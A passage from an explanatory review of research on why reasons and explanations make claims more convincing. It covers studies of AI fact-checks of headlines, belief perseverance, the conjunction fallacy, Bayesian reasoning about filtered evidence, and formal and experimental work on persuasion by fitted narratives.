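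In an independent experiment with political headlines, *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023) also found that people became less likely to believe true headlines that an AI model had wrongly labelled false. They became more likely to believe dubious headlines when the model's response expressed uncertainty. The model was good at identifying false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not improve people's discernment overall. The experiment tested each fact-check as a whole, so it does not show how much of the harm came from the verdict and how much from the reasons.

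In the headline experiment, reasons strengthened wrong verdicts about twice as much as right ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, found that explanations helped people both reject wrong answers and accept right ones on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants chose the right one 27.5 per cent of the time. With an explanation from a language model, they did so 47.5 per cent of the time. Explanations also raised agreement with right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. Even with explanations, though, participants failed to correct just over half of the wrong answers.

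The difference between tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. An LSAT question typically includes the argument to be assessed, so a reader can compare the AI system's reasoning with the text and find where it goes wrong. But a reader who sees a headline about Biden and the troops in Poland, and is told that he visited only Germany, has to know the facts already or look them up. Participants in the experiment had only the headline and the feedback in front of them.

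GPT-3's explanations were a few sentences long and often irrelevant. Newer systems can write more relevant and detailed explanations for either side of a question, which could make wrong verdicts more persuasive than they were in this experiment. It could also make honest explanations much better. Those had the most room for improvement on true headlines, where GPT-3's honest explanations raised belief by only 0.15 points more than a verdict alone.

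## Why being given a reason raises confidence

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, wrong verdicts on headlines were somewhat more convincing when they came with GPT-3's reasons. Psychologists had found several ways a reason could have this effect long before chatbots. But in many of their experiments, people came up with the explanation themselves, which may affect them differently from reading one.

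### Supposing that a claim is true

People become more confident that something is true after they explain how it could be true or imagine that it is. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews the experiments on this *explanation effect*. For example, people who explain why an event might happen in a person's life then think the event more likely, a finding that *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) cites from earlier work.

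Koehler's account of the effect is that people have to treat a claim as true, for a moment, to explain it. Someone trying to work out why vaccine production might be the leading cause of the climate crisis stops asking what warms the planet most and starts asking how vaccine factories warm it. The energy used in freeze-drying now looks like relevant evidence, and they will probably look for more information about vaccine factories rather than coal. Each of these changes favours the claim over its rivals. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they explain it.

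If Koehler is right, reading another person's explanation should have the same effect, as long as the reader has to suppose the claim is true to follow the explanation. But his review covers tasks in which people generate explanations or imagine scenarios, so it leaves open what happens when the reasons come from someone else.

### When someone else supplies the reason

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested the effect of receiving an explanation. In their first experiment, 130 participants read five short passages, each making a claim about history, public health or social policy. One claim was that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Half of the participants also read explanations. The one for the Black Death was that people stayed away from infected individuals, rats and fleas, and that the rich fled to the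 country. Average confidence in the claims, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 58.9 without explanations and 70.0 with them.

The Black Death passage describes what a quarantine involves but gives no evidence that quarantines ended the plague, yet confidence was still higher with the explanation. The explanations raised confidence in all five claims, and raised it by 5 to 16 points overall in four further experiments. The effect has therefore replicated well, although all five experiments used the same five topics. The explanations were also fairly good, with average quality ratings of 5.1 to 6.4 out of 7 in an earlier study by other researchers.

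An explanation can also make the person giving it seem better informed. In the second experiment, 52 participants read the same material as a conversation in which a man called Dave made the claim and, for some participants, explained it. Those who saw the explanation rated Dave's reliability at 58.4 out of 100, compared with 45.0 among those who saw only the claim. In a statistical analysis, this rise in perceived reliability accounted for about 90 per cent of the explanation's effect on confidence. Participants gave both ratings together and the two were strongly correlated, so that figure is tentative. The same pattern would appear if the explanation first made the claim more believable, and people then thought better of Dave for making it.

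The fifth experiment, with 959 participants, varied Dave's expertise directly. In the Black Death passage, he was either a high school student working on a project or a senior researcher at an institute for global health. Explanations raised confidence by 11.25 points when Dave was a novice and by 5.2 when he was an expert. A novice with an explanation (60.25) still convinced people less than an expert without one (64.8), but the explanation closed most of the gap.

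This result suggests that reasons should matter most when people don't know how far to trust a chatbot. Danry and colleagues didn't find that pattern, but they measured trust with a questionnaire after the task. Tešić and Hahn's test was stronger because they assigned speakers' expertise at random.

### An explanation can outlast its evidence

In two experiments at Stanford, Anderson and colleagues tested whether people would give up a theory after learning that its evidence was invented. Participants read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and how each had answered questions about taking risks. Half read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. In the first experiment, which had 70 participants, everyone who read the cases wrote a page explaining the link they had found. Two thirds of them then learned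 that the researchers had made up the information, had given other participants the opposite pattern, and did not know the real relationship.

The researchers then asked what percentage of risky choices successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make. Among people who still believed the cases were real, the "risky" group's answers favoured risk-taking by 66 points more than the "cautious" group's. Among those who knew the cases were invented, the difference was still 37 points. On two other measures, about 71 per cent of the initial difference remained.

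Anderson and colleagues wrote that the theories had survived "virtually intact", which overstates their result. The drop in belief after the debriefing was not statistically significant, but with only 10 to 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. On the main measure, the debriefed "cautious" group averaged close to zero, meaning they saw no relationship between caution and success as a firefighter. But the invented cases had still influenced them, since a comparison group that never saw the cases expected successful firefighters to make 25.5 percentage points more risky choices than unsuccessful ones.

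The second experiment tested whether writing an explanation caused the effect by having only some of its 60 participants write one before the debriefing. The table shows the difference between the "risky" and "cautious" groups on each measure, calculated from the published averages.

| | Not debriefed, no written explanation | Debriefed after writing an explanation | Debriefed, no written explanation |
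|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices, successful minus unsuccessful firefighters (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same for five new test questions | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Between 67 and 84 per cent of the initial difference survived when people had written an explanation, compared with 15 to 48 per cent when they hadn't. Discredited beliefs therefore persisted even without a written explanation, but writing one made them more persistent. The evidence is less consistent than the table suggests, because on the first measure alone the effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant, and it made no difference to people who had seen the "risky" cases.

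Anderson and colleagues propose that this belief persists because a causal account becomes independent of the data that prompted it. A participant who has reasoned that firefighters must sometimes take risks to save lives still has that argument after the two cases are discredited. In the first experiment, people who wrote down a general principle of this kind kept more of their belief than people who restated the case details. In the second experiment, the relationship was in the same direction but weaker and not statistically significant.

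Participants seem to have kept their theories even though they understood and believed the debriefing. In interviews afterwards, they could describe it accurately and voiced no suspicion of it, but thought it irrelevant to what firefighters are really like. One participant who had seen the "risky" cases warned the researchers that nobody could possibly be convinced of the opposite. Whether it is reasonable to keep an argument after its evidence has been discredited is a separate question that depends on how good the argument was.

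People's beliefs about themselves persist in a similar way. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, told participants that they had done well or badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores were predetermined and random. The false scores still affected how participants rated their ability. The two experiments, with 204 participants, did not depend on written explanations, although people may well have explained their supposed success or failure to themselves.

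*Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, a follow-up with the firefighter cases, tested whether belief depends on which side's causal arguments come to mind more easily. Participants wrote explanations for both theories so that the researchers could compare the arguments on each side, and the results matched the prediction.

In all of the firefighter experiments, participants came up with the explanations themselves. Someone who reads an AI system's explanation has put less work into it and may forget it sooner. But many people would struggle to think of any reason why vaccines would cause climate change, and the system supplies one. If they later learn from a correction that vaccine plants emit less carbon monoxide than the system implied, they may still remember its true claim that freeze-drying uses a lot of energy. Danry and colleagues measured belief immediately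 after the explanation, with no correction, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens.

### Reasons in form only

A reason may influence people even when they don't think about its content. The evidence usually cited is a photocopier experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies at a university in New York and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

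| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed (15 people) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) |
| Large favour | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing to any small request that came with a reason. When the favour was large, people had more to lose and seemed to think about what the experimenter said, so the empty reason had no effect.

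Popular accounts usually leave out the results for large favours. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticises a business book for claiming that the empty reason worked just as well as the real one. Across small and large favours combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 50 per cent with an empty one and 62.5 per cent with a real one. For small favours alone, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, but with a standard error of 14, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points. The difference between this effect and the one for large favours is even less certain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

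The original study has also replicated poorly. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports three experiments at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was "because I feel really sick". If any reason would do, the two should have worked equally well. The second and third experiments included the requests from the original study and did not reproduce its results. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which fits their original table but is a much weaker claim than the one the study is famous for. Gelman looked for an exact replication and found none.

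Unlike the firefighter participants, people at the copier received their reasons from someone else. But they were deciding whether to let a stranger go first, which they could do without believing anything in particular. The phrase "have to" may also have suggested some urgency, in which case the reason was not completely empty.

The trivia half of Danry and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing whether empty reasons make a claim more convincing. If the form of a reason were enough, even GPT-3's irrelevant explanations should have made wrong verdicts more convincing. They had no detectable effect, though the verdicts may already have been so convincing on their own that explanations could add little.

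### The feeling of understanding

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, explained step by step how the devices worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People recognise a device, can name its parts and know what it does, and they mistake this familiarity for knowledge of how it works.

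Explaining can increase confidence in a claim or expose gaps in someone's understanding, depending on how much detail the task requires. In the firefighter experiments, writing an explanation made a belief more persistent. To explain why risk-takers make good firefighters, a participant needs only one plausible story, and nothing in the task shows whether it is true. To explain how a zip works, a participant has to connect each part to the next and gets stuck at any step they don't understand.

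Someone who reads a ready-made explanation does not face the second kind of test. The vaccine explanation moves from freeze-drying to carbon monoxide to a worse climate crisis, and a reader can follow it without noticing that they can't explain how freeze-drying would produce carbon monoxide. Tešić and Hahn note the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that an explanation can increase the sense of understanding without increasing understanding itself.

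The original illusion concerns explanations that people try to produce, but *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2021) provides some related evidence about explanations they receive. In two experiments, participants judged whether short arguments about natural phenomena were logically valid and rated their confidence. Some arguments explained the phenomenon mechanistically, in terms of forces and causes, and others in terms of what something wants or believes. After accounting for accuracy, Schoenherr and Thomson found greater overconfidence for invalid mechanistic explanations and for valid explanations in terms of wants and beliefs. The vaccine explanation as the assistant gave it is mechanistic and invalid. However, participants rated their confidence in judgments about logic, so the experiments do not show that they felt they understood the phenomenon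 or believed the conclusion.

### A good story can seem more probable than a simple one

People sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of the same story. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Many people think it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this cannot be right. The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

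P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is never more than 1, so the combination can never be more probable than A alone. Psychologists call the tendency to judge it more probable the *conjunction effect*, or the *conjunction fallacy* if they consider it an error.

Adding a reason to a claim creates a conjunction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that freeze-drying is the reason. The probability that the claim and the reason are both true is then 5 per cent. But the longer version describes a mechanism, and it may well seem more likely than the claim alone.

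Becoming more confident in the headline itself is different. A reader who goes from 10 to 20 per cent confidence in the headline after hearing about freeze-drying breaks no rule of probability, because the reader has received new information, or what looks like it. The conjunction effect shows that added detail can make a story seem more probable while making it less probable, but not that the detail also makes people believe the original claim.

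The conjunction effect is well documented in experiments where participants read descriptions supplied by researchers, but researchers disagree about what it means. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, argue that the conjunction rule assumes a fixed model of the world, as with a coin that everyone knows to be fair. Outside games of chance, people usually expect to learn something from an outcome, and they may judge its likelihood by how little it would surprise them.

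Maguire and colleagues define surprise by comparing two ways of describing an outcome. Twenty tosses of a fair coin take 20 bits to record, one for each toss, but if all 20 come up heads, a very short instruction to print 20 heads reproduces the sequence. Their measure of surprise is the number of bits the shorter description saves, divided by the number probability theory would require. By this measure, four heads followed by two tails is less surprising than four heads alone, because the longer sequence looks more like a typical result of fair tosses, even though it is less probable (1 in 64 compared with 1 in 16). Maguire and colleagues prove that for any probability model, some long sequence of events is unsurprising although a shorter part of it is surprising.

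They also ran two experiments, in which the conjunction effect became weaker when they reworded the problems to remove the kind of uncertainty people might learn from, and when they let participants learn how the outcomes arose. Both results suggest that many participants are answering a sensible question about surprise instead of making a mistake about probability.

This is a plausible account of what people mean by "likely", but it does not overturn the conjunction rule, because the proof concerns a different quantity, which Maguire and colleagues call subjective likelihood. Given Linda's description, it may be less surprising that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, but feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers. Someone deciding whether to believe the vaccine headline needs to know how probable it is. If they go by how unsurprising the story sounds,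 a well-chosen detail in a false explanation can mislead them even when they judge the surprise correctly.

### What makes an explanation seem good

Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, tested how the structure of an explanation affects how probable it seems. They gave 221 students, playing the part of a doctor, scenarios in which one invented disease, or two together, would account for a patient's symptoms. The students were told how common the cause was and then estimated how likely the patient was to have the suggested disease. Explanations that accounted for more of the symptoms seemed considerably more probable. Whether the explanation involved one disease or two made no detectable difference, and how common the cause was had only a small effect.

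Preferring explanations that account for more symptoms can be rational, since observing two predicted symptoms is better evidence than observing one. But in one part of the experiment, students judged a disease that causes only the observed symptom more likely than one that also causes a second symptom, which the doctor had no equipment to check. This preference is harder to defend, because an unchecked symptom is no evidence against a disease. If the same holds for other explanations, a false explanation could be more convincing when it accounts for exactly what readers have already seen and predicts nothing they would have to look up.

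The study's design may partly explain why how common a cause was had only a small effect. Each student saw only one level (10, 20 or 30 per cent) but saw explanations with several structures, so differences in structure were easier to notice. The result for one and two diseases also does not settle whether simple explanations have an advantage. Shimojo and colleagues stated the combined probability of two diseases, whereas earlier work had found that people tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes even when those are less probable. In their second experiment, simplicity mattered more after they told participants about the structure of explanations.

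People's existing beliefs also affect how good an explanation seems. In *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017) ran five experiments, each with slightly over 200 people. Participants read short reports of invented studies and rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the researchers' hypothesis explained the results. Some reports had a credible hypothesis, such as a link between anabolic steroids and physical strength, while others had an implausible one, such as a link between eating pizza and immunity to flu. The reports were otherwise closely matched.

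Participants rated credible hypotheses as better explanations than incredible ones in every experiment. The average ratings were 1.14 and 0.26 in the first experiment, and 0.95 and −0.01 in the third. The difference in the third was larger than the difference between studies of about 10,000 people (0.73) and studies of about five (0.21). Credibility also influenced how people used statistics. In the fourth experiment, some reports described a strong association, such as exceptional strength in 50 of 120 steroid users and 7 of 120 non-users. Others described almost no association, with exceptional strength in 26 users and 24 non-users. Strong statistics clearly raised ratings only when the hypothesis was credible. In the fifth experiment, which presented the same numbers as pie charts, strong statistics also raised ratings of incredible hypotheses, though less than those of credible ones.

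The results are consistent across the five experiments, but every experiment used the same four hypotheses, two credible and two not. Colombo and colleagues also asked participants how well a hypothesis explained some results, not whether they believed it. A similar bias is well established in research on logic. People tend to accept an argument as valid if they already believe its conclusion and to reject it if they don't. Schoenherr and Thomson illustrate this with the argument that everything people smoke is good for their health, people smoke cigarettes, and so cigarettes are good for their health. The conclusion follows from the premises, but readers find it hard to accept the argument as valid because they know the conclusion is false.

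An explanation is therefore likely to seem better to someone who half believes the claim than to someone who thinks it absurd. This should limit how much reasons can raise belief in a headline as implausible as the one about vaccine production. But in their second experiment, Colombo and colleagues found that causal wording made incredible hypotheses seem like better explanations, while ratings of credible hypotheses did not change. The reports said either that one thing "causes" another or that it "is associated with" it. They found no such effect in their first experiment, which used "leads to" instead of "causes".

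## When a good explanation is evidence

A good explanation is often a reason to become more confident in a claim. People who know why something is true are more likely to be able to explain it than people who are guessing, so a good explanation is some evidence that the speaker knows. Participants in Tešić and Hahn's experiments may have reasoned this way when they judged Dave more reliable after he explained his claims. An explanation should add less confidence the more easily someone could have explained the claim equally well if it were false.

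### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(explanation this good | claim true) ÷ P(explanation this good | claim false)

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 0.30 chance of being true, so the odds are 3 to 7. An explanation as good as the one on the screen would appear with probability 0.9 if the headline were true and 0.3 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the odds become 9 to 7 and the reader's belief should rise to 0.56. Out of 100 such headlines, 27 of the 30 true ones and 21 of the 70 false ones come with a good explanation, so a headline with a good explanation is true 27 times out of 48.

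If the writer can argue either side equally well, a good explanation appears with probability 0.9 whether the headline is true or false. The ratio is then 1, and belief should stay at 0.30 however good the explanation is. Among the 100 headlines, 63 of the 70 false ones now have good explanations, but a reader who keeps using the old ratio still raises their belief to 0.56. That habit worked when false claims rarely came with good explanations, and the reader can't tell from the text that this has changed. If the writer produces a good explanation for only 60 per cent of false headlines, the ratio is 1.5 and belief should rise to 0.39.

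One reason for the ratio to fall is that arguments have become easy to produce. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation a person or machine needs to find a persuasive message as a key part of the difficulty of persuasion. If a good case for a false claim used to take more work than a good case for a true one, readers could treat a good case as a sign of truth. A system that writes either kind of case in seconds weakens that sign, although experiments have given mixed results on whether language models argue equally well for both sides.

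People can also argue either side. Participants in the firefighter experiments could explain whichever pattern the researchers showed them, so being able to explain a pattern was little reason to keep believing in it after the debriefing.

An assistant's verdict is evidence separate from its explanation. If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, whether the claim is true or false, its verdict alone has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise the reader's belief in that verdict from 0.30 to 0.79. An explanation that the assistant could have written just as well for the opposite verdict should add nothing to that. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, about half of the verdicts were wrong, so even the verdict had a ratio of about 1.

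Apart from the fact that a good explanation exists, the statements inside it may also be evidence if the reader can check them, and each has its own likelihood ratio. Vaccine makers freeze-dry their products whether or not vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, so confirming that they do should hardly change anyone's mind. But it would be practically impossible for the industry's share of world emissions to be below one per cent if the headline were true, so a share that low counts heavily against the headline, whoever mentions it and for whatever reason.

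### Facts that an advocate has chosen

Checking each statement is not enough when the writer chose which ones to include. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, uses the term *Filtered Evidence* for evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, published two essays there on the problem in September 2007.

The first, *The Bottom Line*, describes an imaginary auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs in favour of box B and leaves out those in favour of box A. Yudkowsky argues that these additions can't make the conclusion a better guide to where the diamond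 is, because the arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were. The conclusion mainly shows which owner paid more. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first and then works out a probability. That answer is evidence about the boxes because it would have been different if the signs had been different.

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 was in the clever arguer's position. But a conclusion chosen before the arguments for it can still be informative. An owner who knows that the signs favour box B might be more willing to hire someone to say so, in which case the hiring is itself a clue.

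The signs on the page are also real. The clever arguer may not lie, the stamp on box B is blue, and blue stamps do go with diamonds. It seems that a reader has to become more confident with every true sign, and that an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make anyone believe anything. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, resolves this with a coin. The coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. What the listener should conclude depends on the rule the speaker followed:

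| Speaker's rule | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Name three heads, if there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Name every head | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The first and last rows are Yudkowsky's. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, so three heads give 8 to 1. If the speaker names every head, the listener also learns that the other seven flips were tails, which brings the odds down to 1 to 16. The middle row, worked out in the same way, is closest to the case of an advocate arguing for heads. The listener learns only that there were at least three heads, which is nearly certain with the coin that favours heads and 70 per cent likely with the other. With a hundred flips to choose from, an advocate could almost always find three heads, so naming them would be almost no evidence. An advocate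 making a case about an industry as large as vaccine production has far more than a hundred facts to choose from.

A weak case from a capable advocate is evidence against the claim. In the comments under his second essay, Yudkowsky describes how belief should rise as the clever arguer adds points, then fall sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows there are no more. Another commenter adds that bad opening arguments should already lower belief, since people usually begin with their best. These inferences assume that the advocate is capable. GPT-3 often gave irrelevant reasons for correct verdicts, so a poor explanation from it was weak evidence about whether the headline was true.

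Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side can't assume that an opponent is hiding others, so the opponent's facts count in full. Selection matters most to someone hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only. He thinks two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are just two boxes, because whichever box a sign favors, one of the advocates has a reason to mention it. He doubts that this works for questions with many possible answers.

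### An interpretation fitted to known facts

A persuader can also leave the facts alone and change what people take them to mean. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, built a formal theory of this kind of persuasion. Both sides see the same facts, and the persuader proposes an interpretation of them, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a model. It specifies how probable the facts would be under each possible state of the world. The receiver has a default interpretation and switches if the new one makes the known facts at least as probable:

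P(facts | new interpretation) ≥ P(facts | default interpretation)

Both probabilities are calculated using the receiver's prior beliefs about the world. After switching, the receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, but within the persuader's interpretation.

In the earlier working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) illustrate this with an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed. The entrepreneur's true chance of success has been the same throughout, and before seeing the record, the investor considers every value of that chance equally likely. The persuader, who wants the investor to put money in, says that something changed along the way and that only the later start-ups count.

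| Interpretation | Probability of this exact record | Forecast for the sixth start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance throughout (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| Changed after the first start-up | 2.5% | 67% |
| Changed after the second | 8.3% | 80% |
| Changed after the third | 2.8% | 75% |
| Changed after the fourth | 1.7% | 67% |

The working paper gives the figures for the true interpretation and for a change after the second start-up, and the same formulas give the figures for the other interpretations. Under the true interpretation, a single unknown chance of success applies to all five start-ups, and no value of it makes two failures followed by three successes likely. In the persuader's preferred interpretation, the chance changes after the second start-up, where the failures end, so neither part of the record looks unusual. The record is then five times as probable as it is under the true interpretation.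 An investor who chooses the interpretation that best fits the record will adopt the persuader's, and the forecast chance of success will rise from 57 to 80 per cent.

Every interpretation in the table that includes a change fits at least as well as the truth. This happens because a short random record nearly always contains some pattern, and the persuader can look for it before speaking. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that false interpretations beat true ones most easily when the facts are highly random, as in financial markets.

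### The limits of reinterpretation

A persuader who has to fit the facts can't make people believe just anything. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's second example, an investor called Pat thinks that 20 per cent of actively managed funds are good and will invest only if the chance that a fund is good reaches 50 per cent. The fund on offer had high returns last year. Pat assumes that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones have a year like that, which makes high returns 35 per cent likely overall. The chance that this fund is good is then 43 per cent, so he won't invest.

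If the broker claims that only good funds have high returns, Pat rejects the claim as too good to be true. Good funds are rare, so the claim makes high returns just 20 per cent likely, while Pat's own view makes them 35 per cent likely. The broker can persuade him with a more modest story, in which good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75 per cent of the time. This story also makes high returns 35 per cent likely, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people accept a persuader's story when it fits as well as their own view. Pat then puts the chance that the fund is good at 57 per cent, and invests.

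In general, a persuader can raise the probability someone assigns to a possibility no higher than its prior probability divided by the probability that the default interpretation gives to the facts. For Pat, this limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57 per cent. If he had started at 10 per cent, the limit would have been 33 per cent, and no story about last year's returns could have persuaded him. If a reader gives the vaccine headline a 1 per cent chance of being true and considers the known facts 50 per cent likely, no reinterpretation of those facts can raise the headline's probability above 2 per cent.

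The limit on persuasion loosens as the reader's own view explains the facts less well. More information can therefore help the persuader, because a long list of ambiguous facts is hard to predict exactly under any view. The entrepreneur's record has a probability of only 1 in 60 under the true interpretation, so an investor willing to consider any interpretation could be persuaded that success is 99 per cent likely. By contrast, facts with only one possible reading tighten the limit on the persuader.

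According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, competition between persuaders doesn't reliably help. Each persuader has to fit the facts better than the other, which favours stories that make the facts look inevitable in hindsight. Facts that seem inevitable give people no reason to change their minds, so people tend to keep their initial beliefs. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about two opposed advocates, because his advocates compete to supply facts, while these persuaders compete to explain facts that everyone already has. An opponent can reveal a missing fact and still lose to a story that fits all the facts better.

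### Which assumptions carry the result

A receiver who followed Bayes' rule throughout would be much harder to fool than Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receivers, who don't come up with new interpretations themselves and have no prior opinion about which interpretations are plausible. They choose one interpretation instead of averaging over several, and they don't adjust for the persuader's motives or for the fact that the persuader saw the record before choosing a story.

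The entrepreneur example shows that these assumptions are not equally important. An investor who averages the truth and the persuader's story, weighting each by its fit, still forecasts 76 per cent, so the assumption that receivers choose a single interpretation matters little. If the investor also realises that the persuader could have placed the change at any of four points, and gives each an equal share of the weight, the forecast falls to 70 per cent. If the investor also believes that only one entrepreneur in ten changes abruptly, it falls to 61 per cent, close to the correct 57. Most of the persuader's advantage therefore comes from receivers ignoring how the story was chosen and how plausible it was beforehand.

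Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold, though more weakly, when receivers average across explanations or demand a better fit from biased persuaders. In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, the persuader offers one or more interpretations before knowing what the receiver will observe, so this kind of persuasion doesn't always require seeing the facts first. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes a sophisticated receiver who accepts that one thing causes another only if the data rule out every alternative, including reverse causation. Few explanations of a news headline, even true ones, would pass that test.

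The theory also assumes that the persuader can't change the facts, so it applies to false explanations with true premises. An assistant that invents its facts can persuade more easily, unless the reader checks them.

### Do people judge explanations by fit?

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with 720 people recruited online, half as investors and half as advisors. Each pair saw a company's successes and failures over ten years. Both knew the company had changed its chief executive once, which had reset its chance of success, but the investor didn't know when. The advisor sent a message giving the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Only the last number mattered to the investor, who earned more for estimating it accurately. The other two served as the explanation. A third of the advisors earned more if the investor's estimate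 was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of advisor they had.

In one version of the experiment, the advisors knew nothing that the investors didn't, and the investors knew this. Investors still gave higher estimates after hearing from advisors who wanted high ones, and lower estimates after hearing from those who wanted low ones. Standard economic theories of communication, in which advice matters only because the advisor knows more, predict no such influence. Listening to someone with the same information can be reasonable, since that person may be better at interpreting it. But investors whose advisors stood to gain from a wrong answer gave less accurate estimates than those whose advisors wanted accuracy.

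The clearest evidence that fit matters comes from a version of the experiment in which investors chose between a human advisor's message and a computer's. The computer always sent the correct current chance of success, but its supporting details either fitted the record as well as possible or were random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message when the computer's details fitted well than when they were random. For the same record, the computer's forecast was identical in both cases, so the details must have caused the difference. The effect is modest, and here, relying on fit led more people to the accurate forecast. In separate treatments, Barron and Fries also found that forecasts with good explanations were more persuasive than forecasts with bad ones.

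In the first round of that version, the computer sent the complete truth, and investors chose the human's message 49 per cent of the time. Barron and Fries take this to mean that people can construct stories almost as convincing as the truth. But investors who were guessing would also choose the human's message about half the time, and with 180 choices the true rate could be from about 42 to 56 per cent. A third of the human advisors were also trying to be accurate, so many of the human messages that investors chose were probably not misleading.

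Advisors seemed to understand that fit matters. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current chief executive's chance of success and understated the previous one's, which made their story fit the record better. When the computer's message fitted the record well, advisors also sent messages that fitted better. Barron and Fries say that advisors exaggerated less in these cases too, as the theory predicts, but this result is less certain. The note to their table defines bias as the distance between the advisor's forecast and the advisor's target. By that definition, the negative coefficients would mean that advisors exaggerated more, though the note may be wrong.

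Barron and Fries tried two changes that correspond to the theory's assumptions about receivers. They told some investors what their advisor stood to gain, and asked others to form their own interpretation before reading the advisor's. Neither these changes nor a third brought the average investor closer to the truth. But the advisors in these treatments knew the true process, so investors had good reason to listen to them as well as a reason to be suspicious. In a follow-up registered in February 2025, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries planned to repeat the first two changes with advisors who know no more than the investors. Researchers at the University of California San Diego are studying the two sources of influence together in *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion* (2026), due to run until the end of 2026.

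## Features that make an explanation convincing

In Barron and Fries's experiment, people favoured explanations that fitted facts they already had. Readers also respond to features they can judge without knowing any facts, such as an explanation's length, confident tone, technical appearance, number of cited facts and friendliness. Any of these would be a useful guide to accuracy if it were more common in true explanations than in false ones. An experiment that assigns such a feature at random can show whether it raises belief. But random assignment also removes any link the feature normally has with accuracy, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether it is a good guide.

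### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length and stated certainty of explanations affected belief among 301 people in the United States. Language models answered multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions and explained their answers. Participants then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50 to 63 per cent of the answers were correct. Most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to work out the answers themselves.

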